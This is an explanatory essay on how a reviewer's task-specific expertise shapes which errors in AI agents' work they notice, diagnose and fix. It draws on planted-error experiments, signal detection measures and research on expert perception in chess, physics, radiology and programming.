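# How reviewer expertise determines which agent errors get caught

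## What a reviewer does, and what counts as an expert

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. People use agents to write software, gather information and analyse data, and someone has to judge the results before anyone relies on them. That person, the reviewer, is often the one who delegated the task. What the reviewer knows about the task affects which of the agent's mistakes they catch. Langer, Baum and Schlicker observe in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) that legislation and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings.

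In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to have a coding agent write a function that turns a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations into a total for each member of a club. The agent's function ran and passed the checks that the programmers had to run before handing the work over. But it treated refunds as cancellations and never subtracted them from the total, so a member who paid $50 and got $50 back would still show a balance of $50. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose the error, but a test with a cancelled charge would not, and rerunning the example that came with the task might not. Three of the twelve programmers who faced this version of the task failed to fix the error, and it was the easiest of six. In a timetabling task, where the agent's code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, eleven of twelve failed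 to fix the error.

Dissanayake and colleagues had planted these mistakes in the work so that they could count who found them, which settled in advance what an error was. In everyday delegation, what counts as an error is less clear. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy drawn from users' own reports, defines a delegation failure as an agent's departure from what the user expected about how the work should go. But users' expectations can change during a task. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. One asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had returned five of the six, and decided that five would probably do. Others changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw the options. It seems best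 to define an error as a departure from what the task required, and to distinguish shortfalls that a reviewer knowingly accepts from those the reviewer misses.

### Expertise belongs to a task

An expert is someone with a lot of knowledge and practice of the task under review, and a novice is someone with little, regardless of job title or seniority. A senior engineer who has written Java for twenty years and now reviews an agent's program in Rust is a novice for much of that review. The engineer's sense of how to organise a program probably carries over, but they have yet to learn Rust's particular traps.

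The billing experiment roughly supports this. Programmers who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of the planted defects that the checks did not reveal, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. These percentages are imprecise because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference.

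A reviewer can also be an expert in one part of a task and a novice in another. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that rates teaching videos, and had twelve people with teaching experience rate the same videos without its help. The narration of one biology video wrongly placed the copying of DNA in Prophase I, the first phase of the cell division called meiosis. Cells copy their DNA before division begins. All twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct. Catching the mistake required knowledge of biology, and one rater mentioned lacking the subject knowledge to judge the explanation.

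Something similar happens within a single profession. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied how programmers judge AI-written assertions, which are short statements that a program's output must satisfy. Of the ten programmers who reasoned aloud for the study, nine had more than five years' programming experience, but only one reported much practice in writing assertions. In the main experiment, with 86 programmers, neither general experience nor experience with assertions predicted who judged correctly.

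Research on performance assessment has established that how well a person does one task only weakly predicts how well they do another, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. A good record of reviewing one kind of work is therefore limited evidence of how well someone will review another kind.

### Noticing, diagnosing and acting

A reviewer has to notice that something may be wrong, work out what it is, and act on it. A reviewer can fail at any one of these stages even when they do the others well.

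Reviewers fail most often at noticing the defect, and usually not for lack of effort. Dissanayake and colleagues traced 71 attempts at tasks whose defect the checks did not reveal. In 65 of them the programmer did more than run the compulsory check. But in 23 the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code, and in five more the programmer tested for a plausible but wrong risk. In 35 attempts the programmer produced output that exposed the defect, but in five of those the programmer never grasped what the output meant. The programmers' confidence in the result was also a poor guide, since it was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts that left the defect in place.

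Diagnosis includes working out what the right result would have been, and a reviewer can notice an error without being able to do that. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants ask an agent how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct figure.

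At the last stage, the reviewer may see the problem but not correct it. Another participant in the aquarium task noticed that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting a machine's suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong. The programmers' failures were less deliberate. They recognised the defect in 30 attempts but failed to repair it in four of those. Two more attempts repaired it by other routes, so 28 of the 71 attempts succeeded.

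These losses affect how experiments should be interpreted. A researcher who counts only corrected errors cannot distinguish reviewers who missed an error from those who noticed it but could not fix it, and the two groups need different help. The stages may also require different abilities, since a reviewer can have verification skill, the ability to tell whether finished work is right, without being able to do the work.

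### Catch rates, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

The catch rate, the share of the errors present that a reviewer notices, is a poor measure on its own because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless. Peh and colleagues argue similarly that tests of AI use reward suspicion if examiners count only catches. The remedy is to count false alarms as well, meaning correct work that the reviewer marks as wrong, and to analyse the two together with signal detection theory. Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to human oversight of AI.

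The theory assumes that every piece of work arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, who objects when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong work arouses more suspicion on average, but some errors look innocent and some correct work looks odd. The reviewer's sensitivity is the average difference in suspicion between wrong and correct work. Sensitivity and the threshold are separate, and together they determine the results. A warning that the agent is unreliable may lower the threshold and so raise the catch rate, without making anyone better at telling wrong work from correct work.

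The teaching-video experiment provides numbers for a worked example. The twelve experts first rated twelve videos on ten aspects of teaching, from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues then showed them the AI's score and reasons for each rating, with instructions to "verify, don't copy". The experts marked how much they agreed, also from 1 to 5, and could revise their own rating. They did not know that the researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away. The analysis used 26 of these planted errors and 80 AI scores that were right or nearly right. If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct scores.

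The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ (read "d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) ≈ −0.15 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.1

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half becomes zero, and smaller proportions become negative. The formula subtracts how readily the experts objected to right scores from how readily they objected to wrong ones. It converts the proportions first because equal steps in percentage are not equally hard. Going from 1% to 10% covers more than four times as much of the bell curve's scale as going from 45% to 54%. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong work has a d′ of zero, however many errors that reviewer catches. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 could catch 84% of errors while objecting to 16% of correct work. The experts' d′ of 1.1 is a moderate ability to tell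 right scores from wrong ones.

The experts' threshold for objecting was high. A common measure of it is c, which is minus the average of the two z values. Here c is about 0.7, where zero would mean no leaning either way. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, the experts would have caught roughly 71% of the planted errors but also objected to about 29% of the correct scores. So a good part of what they missed reflects reluctance to object. Some of that apparent reluctance comes from how the study counted misses, because an expert who marked a planted error 3, the middle of the scale, counted as having missed it.

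These calculations assume bell curves of equal width and pool twelve people whose thresholds surely differed. A cruder measure that does not assume bell curves gives a similar result. Dong and colleagues report an "area under the curve" of 0.77, which is the chance that a randomly chosen planted error drew less agreement than a randomly chosen correct score, counting ties as half. A d′ of 1.1 would imply about 0.79.

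The choice of errors matters at least as much as the arithmetic. The experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. They also caught unearned praise more often than unearned criticism (51% against 40%). The researchers left out any error that a person could identify only with knowledge from outside the video, so the 44% excludes mistakes like the one about meiosis, where the experts did worst.

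A catch rate can mislead on its own. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions, which looks slightly better than the teaching experts' result, but they also rejected 26% of the correct ones.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching experts, Dong and colleagues | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Programmers, Kaufman and Murali | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

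The programmers objected more readily but were worse at telling errors from correct work. The table can't be used to rank the two groups, because their tasks were too different. The d′ and c values were calculated from the published percentages.

The right threshold for a reviewer depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose an agent returns 100 pieces of work and five contain errors. A reviewer with the teaching experts' rates would catch about two of the five and object to nine or ten pieces of sound work, so around four in five objections would be groundless. That may be acceptable where a missed error could injure somebody. For recipe lists it probably isn't, and a reviewer who learns that most objections are groundless has some reason to raise fewer.

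In the same experiment, the experts agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct scores (2.7 against 3.9 on average), yet they revised their own ratings about equally seldom, 21% of the time beside a planted error and 17% beside a correct score. Keeping a sound rating beside a false score is the right response, and only about a sixth of the revisions beside planted errors moved towards the false score. The low rate of revision beside correct scores is harder to justify, because the experts' own ratings left room for improvement. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' first ratings were on average 0.87 points from the reference rating, and the gap was still 0.73 after they had read the AI's scores and reasons. One researcher had set the reference with access to the AI's comments, which may make the AI look more accurate than it was, but the remaining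 gap is about as large against references built only from the experts' unaided ratings. Experts appear to have often agreed with a score that differed from their own without changing their own.

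## How experts notice that something is wrong

Experts often sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Psychologists attribute this to the way long practice organises memory. They developed this explanation by studying chess players, physicists and radiologists, but only a few of their experiments involved finding mistakes.

### Chunks, schemas and expectations

Suppose an agent compiles a table of a small grocery shop's accounts for the year, in thousands of dollars, and two people review it. One has kept the shop's books for years, and the other has never done any bookkeeping.

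| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 200 | 208 | 204 | 300 |
| Cost of goods sold | 150 | 156 | 153 | 150 |
| Gross profit | 50 | 52 | 51 | 150 |

The novice checks that each profit equals sales minus cost, and it does. The last cost figure looks ordinary because it matches the one for January to March. Profit has tripled, but the quarter includes Christmas, so the increase seems like good news.

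The bookkeeper reads the twelve numbers in chunks. A chunk is a familiar group of elements that memory stores and recognises as one unit, and here each quarter's sales and cost form one. Recognising a chunk activates a schema, a stored outline of how a kind of situation normally goes. In this shop, goods cost about three-quarters of what they sell for, and a busy Christmas raises both figures. The bookkeeper therefore expects a cost of around 225 beside sales of 300, but finds 150. The mismatch draws the bookkeeper's attention to the last column before they can explain it.

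The expert then reasons more slowly to find the cause. The shop might have raised its prices, or someone might have miscounted the stock. But the missing 75 is about what the shop spends on goods in one month of that quarter, and the invoices show that the agent left out December. The novice did the arithmetic correctly but had no expected figure to compare with the 150.

### Chess positions and computer programs

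The evidence for chunks began with chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones. Masters could also rebuild a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) tried to work out what masters see in those five seconds. They had a master, a strong amateur and a beginner each look at a position and then rebuild it from memory on an empty board.

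On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

So the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon argued that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but that each of a master's items is a group of four or five pieces. The master does not seem to have relied on remembering whole games either. In a further test, the master recognised four of nine positions from published games but recalled them only slightly better than the other five (83% of pieces against 79%).

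After this experiment, the master said that some positions were troubling because they looked "unreasonable", and a number of the positions did come from games between weaker players. This is only one player's comment, but it bears directly on reviewing because it describes a mismatch with expectation that the player noticed without looking for one.

*Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers* (McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues, 1981) reports a similar experiment with 53 programmers and a 31-line program. Half of each skill group saw the program in working order, and half saw its lines shuffled. In each of five rounds, they studied it for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts recalled more of the working program than beginners did, and their lead grew with each round. By the last round, all three experts who saw this version remembered the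 two lines that open a nested loop, a common way to read in a grid of numbers, while at most two of the twelve beginners remembered either line. Experts and beginners did not reliably differ on the shuffled program, though with three experts in each condition, only a very large difference would have shown up.

Experts keep a small advantage even on random material, although textbooks went on to report that they lose it entirely. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, where the master recalled about two pieces from random boards and the beginner about three. Most of the experiments were too small to detect the difference on their own. For every extra 400 chess rating points,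 players recall roughly one more piece from a random board, compared with about five more from a sample of real play.

Gobet and Simon's main explanation is that random boards contain a few familiar groups of pieces by chance, and masters know more of these groups. A computer program that they had trained on real games also recalled more of the random positions as it stored more chunks. Gobet and Waters, in *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, tested 36 players and found that the advantage does not depend on one method of shuffling. It also seems to extend beyond chess. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found that experts did better in 49 of 55 experiments on fields that included music, sport and programming. The average correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41,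 or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that probably went unpublished. For programming alone, the uncorrected correlation was 0.36.

Experts know many small fragments as well as larger outlines, and they can still use the fragments when the larger structure is missing. For example, a programmer reviewing a badly organised program may still recognise a faulty loop.

### Physics problems and what a schema leads people to look for

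An expert can recognise a group of pieces without having an expectation about what should come next. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied the larger structures that supply such expectations. Eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics each sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any.

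Both groups sorted the problems into eight or nine piles on average. The undergraduates grouped problems that featured the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the doctoral students grouped problems governed by the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates. Experts apparently don't always recognize things faster than novices, at least when recognition depends on features not stated in the text.

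Chi and colleagues also had two experienced physics teachers think aloud while reading 20 problems. One of them had a candidate law in mind after reading, on average, a fifth of each problem. In one problem, a block falls onto a spring, and the reader must find the spring's maximum compression. On reading that the block falls, the teacher thought of conservation of energy, then read on for specific details, including a definite end state and any friction that would dissipate energy. Chi and colleagues describe these as slots in the schema that the reader tries to fill from the text.

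A novice reading the same problem recalled a formula for gravity and a formula for springs, and set the two forces equal:

Mg = kx, so x = Mg/k

Here M is the block's mass, g the strength of gravity, k the stiffness of the spring and x the compression. The algebra is correct, but the answer gives the point at which the block would eventually rest, and a falling block overshoots that point. With h for the height of the block above the spring, conservation of energy gives:

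Mg(h + x) = ½kx²

A physicist reviewing the novice's answer would probably object quickly, because the drop height h appears nowhere in it. The answer implies that a block dropped from a rooftop would compress the spring by the same amount as one dropped from a hand's width above it. The solution omits something but contains no false line, so a reviewer has to know what should have been there to notice the error.

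Schemas can also mislead experts. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that experts judged problems mostly by the underlying physics but did clearly worse when problems shared surface features. Expectations can even make people miss things in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

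### Radiologists at a glance

Reading mammograms is closer to reviewing than remembering chess positions is, because radiologists are looking for abnormalities. Evans, Haygood and Cooper (2016), in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, report that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms after seeing them for half a second, with a d′ of about 1. They did no better than chance at locating the abnormality. The radiologists had about 20 years' experience on average, according to BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), which also reports that radiologists often describe having hunches at first glance.

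The ability to notice that something is wrong depends on training. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, tested 27 radiologists and 23 students with no medical training. The students did no better than chance overall, even after a short presentation on the common signs of abnormality and with unlimited time to look. The radiologists did better than chance with only half a second. A separate group of radiologists, who had unlimited time but were told to give only a first impression, did not consistently do better than those who had half a second.

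A proper search adds a great deal to a first glance. Raat and colleagues cite earlier work on chest X-rays in which radiologists reached a d′ of 1.0 after seeing the image for a fifth of a second and 2.5 when they could examine it freely. Several theories of how radiologists work therefore have two stages. In the version closest to the bookkeeper's case, the radiologist first compares the whole image with a schema of a normal one, then uses any departures to guide the search.

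The half-second impression doesn't fit that version perfectly, because it doesn't tell radiologists where the abnormality is. They can also sense abnormality, though less well, in an image of a woman's healthy breast when the other breast has cancer. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, found some of the same ability with mammograms taken before any cancer was visible. In these cases the radiologists cannot have been recognising a lump. Raat and colleagues describe another experiment in which blurring the images nearly eliminated the ability. This suggests that the cue lies in fine texture, but researchers have not identified it.

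Such hunches are also unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists rated the same mammograms twice, viewing them for half a second each time. Only 13 matched their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the researchers' minimum standard, and different radiologists agreed poorly with one another. A first impression carries some information on average, but it is weak grounds for accepting or rejecting any one piece of work and is more useful as a reason to look more closely. Experts do seem to look more closely when a case calls for it. In *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, experts reading chest X-rays responded faster than novices when the nodules were obvious and more slowly when they were subtle.

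### Errors that break a pattern and errors that break none

If experts notice errors because the errors don't match patterns stored in memory, their advantage over novices should be largest on errors that break a familiar pattern and should mostly disappear on errors that don't.

The grocery accounts contain an error of this harder kind. The agent took the April to June figures from the previous year's file. The table shows sales of 208 and costs of 156, but the correct figures are 212 and 159. Costs are three-quarters of sales in both years, and the agent calculated the profit correctly from the wrong numbers, so nothing in the column conflicts with what the bookkeeper expects. To find the error, either reviewer would have to compare the table with the right year's records, which takes patience more than knowledge of bookkeeping.

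The bookkeeper might keep a small advantage even here, from having seen people open the wrong year's file before. Experts appear to remember patterns of error as well as patterns of sound work. Freeman found in *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs* that six professional programmers recalled bugs in larger chunks than students did. Knowing the usual mistakes can help a reviewer decide where to check when the work looks fine.

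Whether an error breaks a pattern depends on what the reviewer knows. A billing program that never subtracts refunds conflicts with what any bookkeeper expects, but a programmer who has never handled accounts may see nothing wrong with the code. If researchers decide which errors broke a pattern after learning which ones the experts caught, the prediction cannot fail. They have to classify the errors beforehand, based on what they already know about the reviewers' expertise.

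The chess results support the prediction only indirectly, because they measured recall rather than error detection. Shuffling the pieces removed most of the master's advantage in recalling the board, but a master would presumably still see at once that a shuffled board could not have come from a sensible game, and a beginner might not. The experiments with shuffled programs have the same limitation, and the physics experiments measured how people classify problems, not how well they find faults in solutions. Some early evidence even counted against a general expert advantage in finding faults. McKeithen and colleagues mention studies from the 1970s in which more skilled or experienced programmers were no quicker to debug a program, although those studies measured time and not the share of errors found.

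Kuo and Prat (2024), in *Computer programmers show distinct, expertise-dependent brain responses*, came closer to a test by recording the brain activity of 45 programmers as they read lines of Python piece by piece and judged whether each line was acceptable. Some lines broke the rules of the language, while others followed the rules but combined items, such as variable names, whose everyday meanings did not belong together. Broken rules produced a response 0.5 to 0.8 seconds after the offending item appeared. This response was stronger in more expert programmers, who were also more likely to reject those lines. Odd meanings produced a different response that did not vary with expertise, and experts were if anything slightly more willing to accept those lines.

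This fits the prediction, since the experts' advantage appeared with a pattern that only programmers learn. But odd variable names make little or no difference to what a program does, so the experts may have been right to let them pass. The experiment did not include the errors that matter most in reviewing an agent's code, which are those where the code follows every rule but computes the wrong thing.

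A mismatch can also register in the brain without the person acting on it. In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity*, Bergum, Maurer and colleagues (2026) had 24 programmers predict the output of short pieces of Java code. Half the pieces contained something valid but misleading. In one, the indentation made an "else" instruction appear to belong to one condition when the computer would attach it to another. About 0.4 to 0.7 seconds after first looking at the misleading part, the programmers had a brain response resembling readers' response to an unexpected but plausible word. Yet correct answers fell from 88% on the clear versions to 70% on the misleading ones, while the share of pieces they rated easy fell only from 86% to 82%.

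Many of the programmers who went wrong therefore had little sense of difficulty. The brain responses are averages over many attempts, so they may have come mainly from the successful ones. The layout had suggested a familiar but false pattern, which could mislead an expert who relies on layout as easily as anyone else. To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to first measure reviewers' knowledge of the task, then give them work with both kinds of error planted in it and count their catches and false alarms.

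## Which errors experts and novices catch in agents' work

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of such a test in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They gave 20 employees of a large technology company the same agent and task, then had them review documents containing planted errors. The employees were split evenly among data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers, so their knowledge of data analysis varied widely.

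The main task came from a real hiring process for data scientists. Job applicants had several days and no AI, whereas the participants had 30 minutes and an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a code editor. Participants had to use records of how people spend their working time to build a first version of a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and commentary. The records did not show who had left, which participants could read in the brief, so they had to invent a substitute for the missing column and work out what a model trained on it could show.

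### Label leakage

In data science, a label is what a model learns to predict, and features are the information it uses to predict it. Label leakage means that the features reveal the label in a way that would not carry over to real use. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent only the brief, it made this mistake by default. It invented a label by applying a rule to the features, then trained a model to predict that label from the same features.

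Suppose the agent decides that employees leave if they work more than 10 hours a week outside office hours and spend less than 30 minutes a week with their manager.

| Employee | After-hours work (hours) | Time with manager (minutes) | Agent's label | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | Leaves | Stayed |
| B | 12 | 20 | Leaves | Left |
| C | 3 | 60 | Stays | Left |
| D | 11 | 45 | Stays | Stayed |
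| E | 2 | 15 | Stays | Stayed |
| F | 15 | 5 | Leaves | Stayed |

A model trained on the hours and minutes can learn the rule the agent made up and get all six labels right, so the notebook shows an accuracy of 100%. The data do not contain what the six people really did. The model is right about three of them, while always predicting "stays" would be right about four.

The usual safeguard, testing a model on people whose records it did not see in training, doesn't help here because the agent labelled those people with the same rule.

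A reviewer could find the error by tracing how the agent made the label and comparing that with the list of features. The leaky models' accuracies of about 90% or more are another clue, because a data scientist might well doubt that anyone can predict resignations so accurately from meetings and email. Predicting a later week's label from earlier weeks' records would avoid the leakage, but the label would still be invented, and the company would need real records of departures before relying on the model.

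### Who noticed the leakage

Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices by asking about their experience, practice and confidence in seven data skills. The experts were one software engineer, two product managers and all five of the data scientists.

Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Seven of the nine novices and four of the six experts in this group submitted models with label leakage, and none of them noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists in the expert group, noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and one of them had completed only about an eighth of the required work when time ran out. The AI system that Ma and colleagues used for first-round grading also sometimes missed the leakage, and two researchers had to correct its scores.

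After the task, Ma and colleagues tested whether participants understood their own submissions. They asked which model the submission used, what its label consisted of, which features it had, whether the data lacked a real label and whether the model suffered from leakage. Experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. Four of seven experts but only one of ten novices could explain their model's features. This probably explains much of why novices missed leakage, because someone who doesn't know what went into a model can't see that the label came from the same measures as the features.

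Expertise helped little when people didn't examine the agents' work. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding, among the lowest scores in the experiment. One of them, a data scientist, gave the work to three subordinate agents, chose not to examine their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five novices could not say afterwards whether the data had included a real label, although the answer was in the brief.

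Checking the agent's work was not enough for novices to catch its errors either. One designer kept reading the agent's responses but admitted being unable to "really pick out issues". Two other novices had agents check the work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the notebook met all the requirements. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage. Only four participants, all experts, gave the agent substantive criticism of its method. They included the two who recognised the leakage.

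Participants who said beforehand that they would trust an agent with data analysis ended up more confident in their notebooks (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no better.

These results are weaker evidence about expertise than they may seem. Calculated from the published averages and spreads, the gap in understanding is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so chance could have produced it. Ma and colleagues also graded how sound each notebook's reasoning was, and experts scored 59% against 50% for novices. With 17 notebooks, that difference is too small to establish that the experts' work was better.

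The expertise score relied on self-ratings. It also counted frequent use of AI for data work as a sign of expertise, so it may have classed as experts some people who mostly delegate such work. And the 30-minute limit penalised careful work. Experts' notebooks were about 15 percentage points less complete than novices', and participants who understood their notebooks well had completed 30%, compared with 76% for those who did not. More experts might have found the leakage if they had been given several days, as the job applicants were.

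### Errors in the text and errors in the evidence

The main task could not show who catches which errors in the same piece of work, because each participant had built a different notebook and some had built almost nothing. Two further tasks allowed this comparison by having participants work, without AI, on the same documents, which Ma and colleagues presented as an agent's output. The documents covered a company's use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and whether heavier users spent more or less time in meetings and on email. Participants first edited a plan for the analysis, then read a finished notebook and wrote the next instruction they would give the agent, including their criticisms.

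Ma and colleagues planted eight errors, five of which appeared in both documents. The table shows how many of the 20 participants raised each one.

| Planted error | In the plan | In the notebook | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who never used Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Uses only one measure of adoption | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
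| Chooses a bar chart of correlations to show to decision-makers | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Stretches a chart's axis so that tiny differences look large | – | 3 | 3 |
| Describes data preparation that the code does not do | – | 0 | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations are almost zero | – | 0 | 0 |

A reader could find the first five errors in what the documents proposed. For example, the plan called for removing everyone with no days of Copilot use, which would make it impossible to calculate what share of employees had adopted Copilot. To find the last three, a reader had to compare a claim or a picture with the code or numbers behind it.

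Participants had two chances to catch each of the first five errors and only one chance to catch each of the others, which exaggerates the contrast. But the contrast remains when only the notebook is counted. There, on average, 5.6 participants raised each of the first five errors and one raised each of the last three. The same error could also be harder to catch in a finished notebook than in a plan. Twelve people objected to leaving out non-users when they edited the plan, but only five objected in the notebook, though some may not have wanted to repeat themselves.

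Ma and colleagues did not break these counts down by expertise. But all eight experts must have missed the two errors that nobody raised, and neither error took much expertise to catch. Correlations run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship, and the ones in the notebook were around −0.005. The commentary explained what a high or a negative correlation would have meant but never mentioned that there was essentially no relationship. Anyone who had taken a basic statistics course could have objected. But the commentary reads naturally, and only someone who checks it against the number has a reason to doubt it. If experts rely on mismatches with familiar patterns, we would expect them to miss this, because the text alone contains no mismatch.

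The counts may understate what people noticed. Participants were writing an instruction for an agent and had no reason to list every fault, so someone who saw that the code loaded unused columns may have thought this too trivial to mention. Ma and colleagues also did not count false alarms, so a higher count could reflect either more skill or a greater readiness to object.

Participants from different professions tended to criticise different things. Designers asked why the analysis was needed and paid attention to the visuals. Product managers asked what the company would receive and who would read it. Data scientists and software engineers looked at the method first. A team with several professions would probably catch a wider range of errors than a team of data scientists, but in this experiment all four professions missed the errors that could be found only by comparing the text with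 the numbers.

### Does experience help people review code?

There is more evidence on programmers, because researchers have long studied how they review one another's work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success depended even more on the hidden error than on the programmer's skill. The billing and timetabling errors were the extremes, and two other tasks fell in between. In one, the agent's program was supposed to list who had attended each class, but it left members out of their second class if they had already checked in to another. Three of twelve programmers fixed this error. In the other, the program was supposed to show each machine's latest status but kept the first reading it found, and four of twelve programmers fixed it.

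Each of these programs worked on ordinary input but broke a requirement in particular cases. Finding the error usually meant thinking of such a case and trying it. But when an agent's mistake made the compulsory checks fail and a comment explained the problem, programmers easily identified it.

A larger experiment suggests that general experience helps only a little. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through a freelancing website and asked them to build part of a small web application with attention to security. Some used the free version of Google's Gemini, some the paid version and some no AI. Among the 138 who produced a working program, those with more years of programming wrote somewhat more secure code. The correlation was 0.2, so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in security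 scores.

Security experience made no detectable difference. Developers with it scored 1.95 out of 5 on average, and those without it scored 2.20. Jost and colleagues counted anyone who had taken a security course as experienced, so the category may have been too broad to identify people with real expertise. The scores also reflect how well developers wrote code and instructed the AI, not only how well they reviewed code.

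About 19% of the developers who used Gemini still stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those without AI. But around 95% of both groups left their programs open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which one website secretly sends commands to another as a user who is logged in there. Preventing it takes an extra safeguard. A program without that safeguard contains no line that looks wrong, so a reviewer has to know that the safeguard should be there, just as with the height of the fall missing from the physics solution.

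In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from general experience. They watched 14 professional developers use an agent on tasks with security risks that the instructions did not mention. None mentioned security in their first request, and only two caught a security problem. One noticed that the agent's program for editing user profiles took the user's identity from the request itself, so anyone could change another person's profile by putting in that person's ID. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and learned of a type of attack they had not thought of.

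The two developers who caught the error had started their careers at different times relative to the arrival of AI coding tools, and Bappy and colleagues found no sign that this timing predicted success. They could hardly have detected a trend with only two successes and no participant with more than five years of professional experience. The successes suggest two ways to catch such an error. The first developer knew a specific rule about where a program should get a user's identity, while the second relied on a habit of asking and didn't need to know about the attack.

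Another null result comes from Zare and Assal, who compared novice and experienced developers with and without the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Copilot generally had no effect on the security of either group's code, according to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026). The study examined what people produce with AI, so it is weak evidence of how well either group reviews. Together, these experiments suggest that years in a profession are a poor measure of the knowledge needed to catch a particular error, but they don't show that this knowledge is unimportant.

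### Knowledge that reviewers have but do not use

Reviewers sometimes miss errors they know how to recognise. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) describes an online experiment in which developers reviewed code that did not properly check its input, a flaw that can let an attacker run database commands through a text box. The researchers then told those who had missed the flaw that the code contained a vulnerability and asked them to look again. According to the summary in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed this well-known and easily detected flaw at first, but a significant portion of them found it after the warning.

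In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested security prompts on 150 people, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection, even when the researchers tailored it to the vulnerabilities in the code. The reviewers seem to have already had the knowledge and needed only a prompt to use it.

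Reminding people about security does not give them knowledge they lack. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) covers programming with ready-made security components, which developers can easily misuse. Participants knew that the researchers would evaluate security, yet many did not recognise that their finished code was insecure. The difference is probably because unchecked input is a textbook flaw, whereas using these components correctly takes more specialised knowledge.

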